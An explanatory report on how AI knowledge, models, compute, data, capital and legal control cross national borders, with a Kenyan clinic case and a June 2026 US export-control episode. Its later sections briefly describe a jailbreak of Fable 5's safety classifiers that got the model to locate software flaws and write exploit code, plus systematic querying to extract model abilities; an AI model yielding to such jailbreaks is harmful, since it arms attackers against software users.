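# Which parts of AI cross national borders: knowledge, models, capital, computing power, data and legal control

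## What are the layers of AI diffusion, and what counts as crossing a border?

AI diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or use artificial intelligence from where it arises to other places and people. The term comes from economics, where it covers the spread of an innovation both within one economy and to others through trade and shared knowledge. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, distinguishes diffusion from productivity. A country first acquires a technology, and higher output is an expected result that may come much later. Acquiring a technology can mean very different things. Researchers in one country may understand exactly how a system works but lack the machines to build it, while a bank in another may use the system all day without being able to build one.

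Most current disputes concern large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train such a model by running a program that processes a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of (mostly specialised) chips. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time.

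A user abroad can reach a model through hosted access or by downloading its weights. With hosted access, the user sends requests through a website, an app or an API (a programming interface that lets one piece of software call another). The weights stay on the provider's servers, and only the model's answers cross the border to the user. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the training data and code remain private, so the model itself can cross the border as a file. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which a firm can, within some limits, download, use commercially without a fee, host where it chooses and adapt by further training.

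The things AI depends on can be divided into six layers. Knowledge means published research and the skill of people who have done the work. Model access is the use of a finished model, hosted or downloaded. Capital is the money that pays for the other layers. Compute includes chips, the data centres that house them and rented time on both. Data is used in training and later in every request. Legal control is the power of a state to make the people and firms involved obey its rules, sometimes well outside its own territory, in which case lawyers call the rules extraterritorial. For example, some American law may apply to a foreign customer who signs up for an American service.

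Some layers contain a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain so concentrated that whoever controls it can deny others access. Advanced AI chips are the usual example, while published mathematics has no chokepoint.

### Movable, permitted, revocable

Two common claims about AI are that it "has no borders", which is about what can technically move between countries, and that "the chips are banned", which is about what the law allows. Technically, a file of model weights can move as fast as the network allows, and a data centre can send its output anywhere, though the data centre itself stays where it was built.

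Governments control what may legally cross a border mainly through export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending or taking an item out of the country in any manner, including by upload. The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this release, called a deemed export, as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who shows controlled designs to a colleague on a work visa may therefore have exported them, although BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists exemptions for permanent residents, citizens and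 certain people with protected status. An export that meets this definition may need a licence, but most do not.

The remaining test is revocability, meaning whether a supplier or a state can withdraw a foreign user's access. A provider can end hosted access in an afternoon, as Anthropic did for every customer of two models in June 2026 after an American order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order's control of access itself as unprecedented. Once weights are on a foreign disk, a state can forbid their use and the developer can withhold the next version, but neither can delete the file remotely.

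In practice, something can pass one of these tests and fail another. A smuggled chip is movable but forbidden. An open-weight model that a developer releases lawfully is permitted and practically irrevocable. A country whose hospitals all rely on a foreign hosted model would look well supplied in any survey of AI use, but it could lose access without any change in its own law.

A layer crosses a border when a person or organisation under another state's authority gains the use of it. Legal control crosses when a person or organisation comes under a foreign state's rules. Crossing therefore does not depend only on where a machine is located. The table applies the three tests to each layer. It is a first sketch to test against the evidence, and the entries for capital and compute are the most likely to need correction.

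| Layer | Can it move? | May it move? | Can someone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes, in papers and in people | Mostly, once published; controlled technology may need a licence | No |
| Model access | Yes, as answers or as a file | Usually, unless a state demands a licence | Hosted access, yes; downloaded weights, no |
| Capital | Yes, quickly | Often, subject to investment screening | Partly: investors can stop paying, states can force a sale |
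| Compute | Chips ship; data centres stay, but their output travels | Advanced chips need a licence for some buyers | Rented time, yes; delivered chips, mostly no |
| Data | Yes, as copies | On conditions that vary by country and type of data | Future transfers, yes; existing copies, hardly |
| Legal control | Not as an object; it follows firms, goods and contracts | Each state claims its own reach, and others may resist | Yes, if the state that made the rule repeals it |

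### A hospital in Kenya

Suppose a hospital in Kenya uses an American company's model, which the company serves from a data centre in Europe. The European data centre is an assumption, but the rest is close to a real case. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which is built into its electronic medical record and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication, the record system sends the notes so far to the model. AI Consult then shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

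Access to GPT-4o crossed the border into Kenya, but the model's weights did not. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that the weights are not public and that the clinics bought use of the model through OpenAI's commercial API under an enterprise licence. In the hypothetical version, the weights do cross one border, when the company copies them from the United States onto its servers in Europe. That transmission fits the American definition of an export if the weights fall under the regulations, although nobody in the hospital would notice it. The company keeps the weights in both places, and only text reaches Kenya.

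No AI chip needs to enter Kenya either, because each request from the hospital runs briefly on the European machines. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 8,000 model calls a day at Penda, with an average wait of under three seconds after engineers reworked the code. Kenyan clinicians get the output of a large stock of compute, but the country has no more computing capacity of its own than before.

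Data travels the other way, out of Kenya, and Kenyan law regulates this flow the most. Penda's system removed names, contact details and national identification numbers before the model processed anything. *The Data Protection (General) Regulations, 2021* (2021), from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), let an organisation base a transfer of personal data abroad on an adequacy decision (a finding that the destination protects data well enough), on necessity or on the patient's consent. A further rule covers data that bears on the strategic interests of the state, but summaries of it conflict. According to the law firm CMS, an organisation must either process the data on a server in Kenya or keep a serving copy there. Vellum's *A note on the Data Protection (General) Regulations* describes both as compulsory and lists some processing of health data as covered. If the rule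 applies to a hospital, using the European server could be lawful under CMS's reading but unlawful under Vellum's. Sector law may add further requirements. Clyde & Co's *Health data protection in Kenya* (2026) describes health insurers as subject to the Digital Health Act 2023 as well as the general Data Protection Act 2019.

Hardly any capital moved, and the money that built the model and the ownership of it stayed where they were. Agweyu and colleagues put the model's average cost at about four US cents per patient, which would come to roughly 40 dollars a day for Penda's thousand or so daily visits. A fee like this pays for a service and gives neither side a stake in the other. Some value also flowed to Kenya through the cloud computing credits and technical guidance that OpenAI gave Penda.

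Knowledge is harder to score. The knowledge of how to train GPT-4o did not reach Nairobi. Penda's own staff worked out how to make such a model useful in a busy clinic, partly by setting the alert thresholds so that clinicians would not learn to ignore the alerts. The trial team has since published the full prompt for anyone to reuse, so this knowledge is leaving Kenya. Korom and colleagues also found that clinicians with the tool began to avoid triggering red alerts, as the share of their visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. If the clinicians did improve their own practice, as the researchers suggest, nobody abroad can withdraw that improvement.

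Legal control crossed borders without any official having to travel. Kenyan law governs the hospital and its patients' records, European data protection law probably covers the processing in the data centre, and American law binds the company that owns the model. Kenya's authorities passed up an opportunity for control when the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, the country's medical device regulator, determined that AI Consult fell outside its oversight.

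If the company closed the account tomorrow, the hospital would keep its records, its prompt and whatever its staff had learned. It might also find a replacement quickly. Korom and colleagues describe AI Consult as model-agnostic, because it sends instructions to a general model and does not depend on one that Penda has trained specially. Another model can replace GPT-4o, although the thresholds would probably need retesting. Being able to switch models protects the hospital less if every adequate substitute comes from the same country and falls under the same export rules. An open-weight model on a local server would avoid that problem, but someone in Kenya would have to supply the hardware.

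The case also supports the distinction between diffusion and its benefits, since the ability to use the model had reached Nairobi whether or not it improved care. In the study by Korom and colleagues, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, independent physicians rated visit records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The later randomised trial, which the Gates Foundation funded, enrolled 9,691 patients and measured their outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI assistance and 2.0% in the group without. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, though the trial could not rule out a modest benefit.

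### Two earlier ways of dividing the field

Andersson Lipcsey distinguishes three routes of AI diffusion by speed. Global value chains, in which countries add successive pieces to a product, are the slowest. Joint research papers are faster, and direct transfers of know-how between firms are the fastest. The study measures all three in sixteen lower-middle-income countries, including Vietnam, Indonesia, Tunisia and Nigeria, and compares the research and know-how figures with those of Sweden, the United Kingdom, France and Hungary. Kenya is not in the sample, which is limited to countries that appear in all the datasets. India does appear in them, but the study excludes it because it considers India a source of AI in its own right.

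Whether China or the United States is the larger supplier depends on the route. In 2020, Chinese inputs made up 19% of the value of Cambodia's exports and 15% of Vietnam's, while American inputs made up under 1% and just under 3%. In AI research the United States had a slight lead, contributing to 7% of the sixteen countries' papers on average, compared with China's 5.5%. The study measures know-how by counting AI questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another. People in the United States answered about 17% of them and people in China about 1%, though language and the site's lesser popularity in China probably explain part of that gap. The four richer countries published 17 times as many AI papers per inhabitant as the sixteen. Output grew faster in the sixteen, by 60% between 2018–2020 and 2021–2023 compared with 25% in the four, but Andersson Lipcsey treats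 the apparent catch-up as tentative.

These are serviceable measures of contact between economies, but they are less specific to AI than the title suggests. The trade figures cover all exports, so Chinese parts in a Cambodian factory's output count as a channel for AI whatever the parts are. Andersson Lipcsey acknowledges that the trade measure lacks a sectoral focus and that the paper leaves out foreign investment, patents, low-income countries and the use of language models. The omission of language models is now the largest gap. The Stack Overflow averages stop at 2021 because answered requests dropped afterwards, possibly because programmers had started to ask ChatGPT, so the series ends at about the time hosted access of the Kenyan kind begins. Andersson Lipcsey asks whether an answer from ChatGPT should count as a transfer from the United States, where OpenAI is based, or from the people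 all over the world whose writing trained the model. The method also does not distinguish what a supplier can withdraw from what it cannot.

*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026), published in the online magazine Lawfare, aims instead to show which institutions deal with which part of AI. It adapts a scheme that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler proposed for the internet in 2000. The infrastructure layer consists of chips, data centres and cloud platforms, the logical layer of models and the software that connects them, and the social layer of the applications people use. Under this scheme, California's law on frontier developers belongs to the logical layer, while the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk applications belong mainly to the social layer.

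This three-layer scheme works well enough for sorting laws and organisations, but it is too coarse for describing what crosses borders. A copy of a model on a server in Nairobi and an API call from Nairobi to a server abroad both sit in the logical layer, but a foreign government can cut off only the API call. Investment and published research have no layer of their own. Sabbah and Uziel concede that data spans all three layers, and that models, or the minerals that go into chips, might deserve their own layers.

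They also note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud data centres, host their own models and sell applications on top, and that no single national or international body oversees everything these companies do. This complicates any division into layers, including the sixfold one. If a hospital gets its model, computing and record storage from one such company, a table would list the three separately, but a single decision at the company's headquarters could end them all.

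## Does AI research still travel freely between countries?

The usual reason for calling knowledge the most open layer of AI is that nobody can withdraw a paper from the people who have read it. How open knowledge is depends on where it is held. Published knowledge is available to anyone in papers, textbooks and public code. Laboratory knowledge, which includes training code, recipes for mixing data and records of failed experiments, stays inside the organisation that produced it. Know-how, such as an engineer's sense that a training run is about to go wrong, is in people's heads and moves when they change jobs.

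### Why publication is legally open

The American Export Administration Regulations do not apply to published technology or software, except for classified material and some encryption software. Publishing means making something available to the public without limits on sharing it further, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors or reviewers, if the author intends to make it public once it is accepted.

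The regulations also exclude fundamental research. They define it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A university group in California can therefore develop a new training method with Chinese students and post it online without an export licence. A company that does the same work but plans to keep the method secret gets neither exclusion, so the regulations apply to its method, although it may still not need a licence.

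In October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the controls would not cover technologies already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The Chinese statement in etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026) is more tentative, since the ministry only "plans" to exclude them. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) not to treat any of the draft's concessions as exemptions already in force.

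The American exclusion protects a manuscript before publication, while the Chinese one covers what is already in the public domain. A Chinese laboratory might therefore have to register before revealing a restricted method for the first time. MOFCOM has promised automatic licences for open-source development and for joint research that uses overseas resources, so these exports would need only registration. That is a light burden, but it would give the ministry a record of these exports.

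Sanctions law can restrict papers that export law does not. In 2026, the handbook for authors at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, linked to an American sanctions tool that covers far more institutions than the conference has to exclude. The journalist Eduardo Baptista reported that the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and said it would redirect the money to other conferences. The organisers then narrowed the rule and apologised. On the conference website, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), they blame a miscommunication with their legal team.

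The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, still bars anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, and any person or institution the organisers reasonably believe is affiliated with them. American law forbids providing services to anyone on the list, and peer review, editing and publishing all count as services. The list includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Their staff can still read everything published at NeurIPS but cannot publish there.

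Governments can also discourage collaboration that remains lawful. In August 2026 the Pentagon required 30 American universities to audit their work with entities on its 1286 list, which names foreign institutions it considers a risk to research security. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city agency 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported the requirement.

### Who writes with whom, and who cites whom

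*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) measures how research moved between countries over three decades. It draws on OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications, for 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and another 1,239,696 papers, published up to 2023, that cite them. For each year, it builds two networks of countries, one based on the number of papers they wrote jointly and the other on the number of citations between them.

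Raw counts mislead because large countries have many links with everyone. In 2021, researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy and only 52 with colleagues in Tunisia. Those 52 papers made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5% of Italy's. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each real link with what chance would produce. For every year they generated 500 random networks in which each country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real total of joint papers or citations. Everything else in these networks is as random as those totals allow, which in technical terms means that the distribution of networks has maximum entropy. Each pair of countries then gets a score:

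z = (observed link − average link in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation of that link in the random networks

Suppose two countries wrote 160 papers together, and the random networks averaged 100 for that pair, with a standard deviation of 20. Their score would be 3, meaning they work together much more than their size and general openness would predict.

From 2017 to 2021, the United States had an average collaboration score above 2 with 46 countries in South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had a score above 2 with 17 countries, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical ties, such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States and China did not score above 2 with each other. Since 2008, Chinese and American researchers have written more papers together and cited each other more often than researchers from any other pair of countries, and both totals have kept rising.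 But the totals rose more slowly than the two countries' output would predict, so their collaboration and citation scores with each other fell between 2000 and 2021.

To see how other countries moved, Gallo and colleagues traced each pair's citation and collaboration scores from 2000 to 2021 and used a clustering algorithm to group pairs whose scores changed in similar ways. In one cluster both scores rise, which they call convergence, and in another both fall, which they call divergence. In the third, citation scores rise while collaboration falls, and in the fourth, citation scores fall while collaboration stays stable. The table shows the clusters for the countries they name among the thirty most productive.

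| Trend from 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the US, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China, no clear trend with the US | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Towards China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

The table shows the direction of change, not how closely countries collaborate. India's score with the United States fell sharply, yet the two countries still collaborate significantly more than chance would predict. Some placements also depend on the method. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other ways of randomising the networks and found the same two poles, but in one repeat Australia converged with both powers, and Russia and Saudi Arabia moved away from the United States. In a simpler comparison of scores in 2000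 and 2021, Spain and Australia also drew closer to both. Gallo and colleagues' summary that developing and some developed countries integrate "only" with China slightly overstates these results.

Gallo and colleagues conclude that China and the United States are "holding back" on working together. The divergence is well established, but politics may explain only part of it. The scores began to fall in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, in which the American government investigated Chinese researchers working in the United States. Most of the largest AI producers have also moved away from one another, including the largest ones in the European Union, where no comparable rivalry exists. The random networks leave out language, distance and visas, and they predict very large flows between two countries whose output is growing fast. Some of the gap between China and the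 United States may therefore be common to any two hubs that each gain smaller partners.

The AI papers in the study also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT. Will Knight of WIRED made a narrower count for later years, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to go through the NeurIPS papers. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, he found 141 with collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories, compared with 134 of 4,497 papers in 2024. The share fell slightly, from 3.0% to 2.7%. Meta's open-weight Llama models featured in 106 of the Chinese papers, so American work was also reaching Chinese researchers as model files they could experiment on.

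### What a citation leaves out

A citation shows that an author knew of a paper, or at least listed it, but not that the author could reproduce the result. Gallo and colleagues measure "knowledge exchange" by adding up citations in both directions, so their score cannot show which country learned from the other. Citation data also do not capture cases where an engineer uses a foreign paper's method in a product and publishes nothing, although this is the kind of transfer that governments worry about.

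Turning a paper into a working system also takes teachers, machines and money. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes universities in Africa, Asia and Latin America that have added AI courses but lack the advanced computing, current curricula and specialist staff to support them. Only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Training a prominent model already costs millions of dollars, and one forecast cited in the paper puts the cost at a billion by 2027. A student in Lagos can download a paper on the same day as a student at Stanford but is unlikely to have the hardware to test it at scale.

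### What laboratories keep to themselves

Outsiders cannot count what a laboratory has decided not to publish, so most of the evidence on secrecy is indirect, such as what developers release to users. The leading American models are mostly closed, so users cannot see their internal structure. Most of China's leading developers release their weights, which makes the structure public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that they still withhold the training data, the pipelines that prepare it and the training code. Users can therefore run and adapt these models, but they do not have everything needed to recreate them.

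The Chinese draft shows in unusual detail which parts of AI a government still thinks are worth protecting. For models above certain thresholds, it would require a licence to export the weights, key checkpoints (saved states from partway through training), underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for making training and inference more efficient. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to check whether they hand over any of these separately, even when no complete model leaves the country. Under the final rules, a Chinese engineer could need a licence to send an unpublished training technique to a foreign partner, but would not need one if the technique had already appeared in a conference paper.

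Delays widen the gap between published research and the work inside AI labs. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) describes the models that staff use internally as typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. Outsiders may get a model months later, and an account of how it works later still or never. They can reproduce some of its abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation), but this does not show them how the original was developed.

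The table in the first section lists knowledge as movable, mostly permitted and impossible to take back. This is true of published papers. The methods behind the newest models are also impossible to take back once they leak, but the first barrier to their spread is each company's interest in keeping them from competitors, both at home and abroad. At present, that interest probably keeps more knowledge from crossing borders than any export licensing rule does. Anyone who wants one of these methods therefore has to get it from the people who know it.

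### Where researchers train and work

Much of the American lead depends on people who trained elsewhere. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. China is the largest source. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

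The ten who went back have had more influence than their number suggests. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned in 2023 to start Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models. American start-ups now build products on Kimi, so some of what Yang learned in the United States has, in a sense, returned there. More recently, Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. No public record shows what either man took with him beyond his published work.

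Sheehan and Zhuang's result covers only researchers who had already arrived, and a country can keep nearly all of them while attracting fewer new ones. At NeurIPS in 2019, 29% of the authors sampled came from China. American institutions employed 59% of all the authors, and Chinese institutions employed 11%. By 2022, nearly half of the authors came from China, and more of the Chinese researchers were staying at home. The share employed by American institutions had fallen to 42%, while the share employed by Chinese institutions had risen to 28%.

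A newer count points the same way, though it covers papers instead of people and may come from a different conference. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that American institutions account for about 32% of the papers at a global AI conference, while mainland China and Hong Kong together account for more than half. Poorer countries usually lose researchers to other countries. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier researchers move abroad, and note that local employers can rarely match what foreign technology companies pay.

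### Foreign staff inside American laboratories

Hiring a foreign researcher brings know-how into a country, but under the deemed-export rule the work can also count as exporting technology. Buchalter's *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026) advises employers that routine workplace access can require a licence, including for staff on H-1B work visas and student work permits. Chipmakers and aerospace firms have worked under the rule for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions, and apply for a licence for each person who needs more access.

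AI laboratories have an extra difficulty, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. If an employee tests whether an unreleased model will help with a chemical weapon, and it does, the answer may be controlled technology. File access logs would not capture this, so Just Security recommends that laboratories log staff prompts to internal models and the responses.

The issue became a public dispute in June 2026 over a Commerce Department order on two Anthropic models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the order as covering access by any foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The department lifted the order on 30 June, but only for those two models. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier suggested a general ban on foreign employees using frontier models at American laboratories, and left it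 out of a June executive order only because the industry objected. However, a week before the Anthropic order, a presidential memorandum had offered AI companies help with vetting their staff, which would make little sense if the government meant to exclude foreign employees.

Just Security argues that foreign staff should be vetted rather than excluded, because a ban would send the best researchers to competitors abroad. Most would need only checks of immigration status and government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models would be asked about travel, business ties and continuing contacts with certain foreign countries, and the few who can copy model weights would face the closest scrutiny.

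It is less clear how much this would help Chinese researchers, the largest group of foreign researchers. Existing licence exceptions let companies release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate arms-export rules, the government's policy is to refuse all licences for them, so Just Security accepts that laboratories may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests. Chinese researchers would be able to stay, but they would face the most restrictions.

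### China's limits on travel

China also restricts this movement by controlling who may leave. For years professors in sensitive fields, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms have needed approval to go abroad. In May 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, that the authorities had begun to require approval for leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some of these engineers previously only had to report their trips. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer.

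By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese industry ministry did not respond to questions, so the number of people affected is unknown. The legal power for such limits comes from public rules that took effect on 15 September. They allow exit bans on anyone the authorities consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

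An exit ban can stop a senior engineer from taking unpublished methods to a foreign employer, which no rule about papers could do. It doesn't affect people who left before the state took an interest in them. Both Bloomberg reports raise the possibility that ambitious engineers will now have to decide earlier in their careers whether to stay or leave. Those who leave would take less knowledge with them, but China would lose whatever they learned afterward.

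## Who can use a hosted frontier model from abroad, and who can cut it off?

People abroad can often use a laboratory's models even if they cannot learn its methods or hire its staff. The weights of a hosted model stay with the provider, so the provider can cut off one customer, one country or everybody by refusing further requests. A government with authority over the provider can order it to do so.

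### What a provider can check

A provider that wants to exclude certain foreign users must first identify them. A user's IP address shows roughly where their device is, although they can disguise this by routing traffic through a server in another country. A payment card shows where the issuing bank is. Business customers also supply a company name, and the provider can look up the owners in corporate registers or ask for proof of ownership.

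A customer's location, payment card and employer don't reveal their nationality. A German engineer who lives in Houston on a work visa, pays with an American card and works for an American firm looks like any other customer in Texas, but American export law counts her as a foreign person. Conversely, an American on holiday in Berlin looks foreign to the provider. Providers know even less about the people using a business account, because a company can connect its own product to a model and serve thousands of people through it. For example, OpenAI can answer requests from Penda Health's record system in Nairobi without knowing who typed them.

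In June 2026, the American government demanded that Anthropic distinguish between users by nationality, but the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality information, according to the law firm HSF Kramer on Mondaq. Doing this widely would mean checking the identity documents of a huge number of people, and business customers would also have to check their own users.

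### How many people use hosted models, and where

Three companies have published figures on use by country, and each counts something different. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, counting one-time and daily users equally. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64%, followed by Singapore with 61%, while the United States was 24th with 28%. The average was about 25% in the global North and 14% in the global South. Microsoft adjusts anonymised data from its own products for market share, internet access and population, so the estimates are probably weakest where people mostly go online by phone.

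Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 measures how intensively each country uses the company's chatbot, Claude. It divides the country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, the United States 3.6 and India 0.27. India still had the second-largest share of all conversations, at 7.2%, after the United States at 21.6%. The index covers only one company's product, and a low score in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude does not measure demand there.

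*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, equal to about a tenth of the world's adults. Use was growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries. The figure counts accounts on consumer plans, so a person with two accounts is counted twice.

These numbers are a better measure of where people use AI than of who depends on it. Penda's clinics, for instance, use OpenAI's API, so a count of consumer accounts leaves them out. A country could rank low in all three data sets and still have a hospital network or a bank that would struggle without one particular foreign model.

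### The companies' own limits

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of the countries where they offer their services, and neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access, although Singapore is on Anthropic's list. American chip controls already used a similar test. They restrict sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

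Determined users get around such limits. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, but according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically.

Developers restrict their most cyber-capable models further, by choosing individually which customers can use them. In April 2026 Anthropic showed a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which anyone could use, ran on the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block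 requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful.

OpenAI initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. The company called this a "short-term step" towards wider release, as quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. It also told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI did not regard such reviews as sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

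### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for two models already on the market.

Accounts of what followed often fail to distinguish between the two models. The table lists them separately, based on the Commerce Department's letters and Anthropic's own statements.

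| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for every foreign person; Anthropic suspends it for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | Commerce exempts a list of approved organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement |
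| 1 July | Returns for users worldwide | Anthropic reports access restored, still for selected partners |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an order to suspend all foreign access. Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences, but it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans whom the order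 did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent him twelve questions about his evidence and legal powers. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued the government. It claimed that the shutdown had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

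Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use it again. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions were approved. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because its users were few enough for officials to approve by name.

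On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

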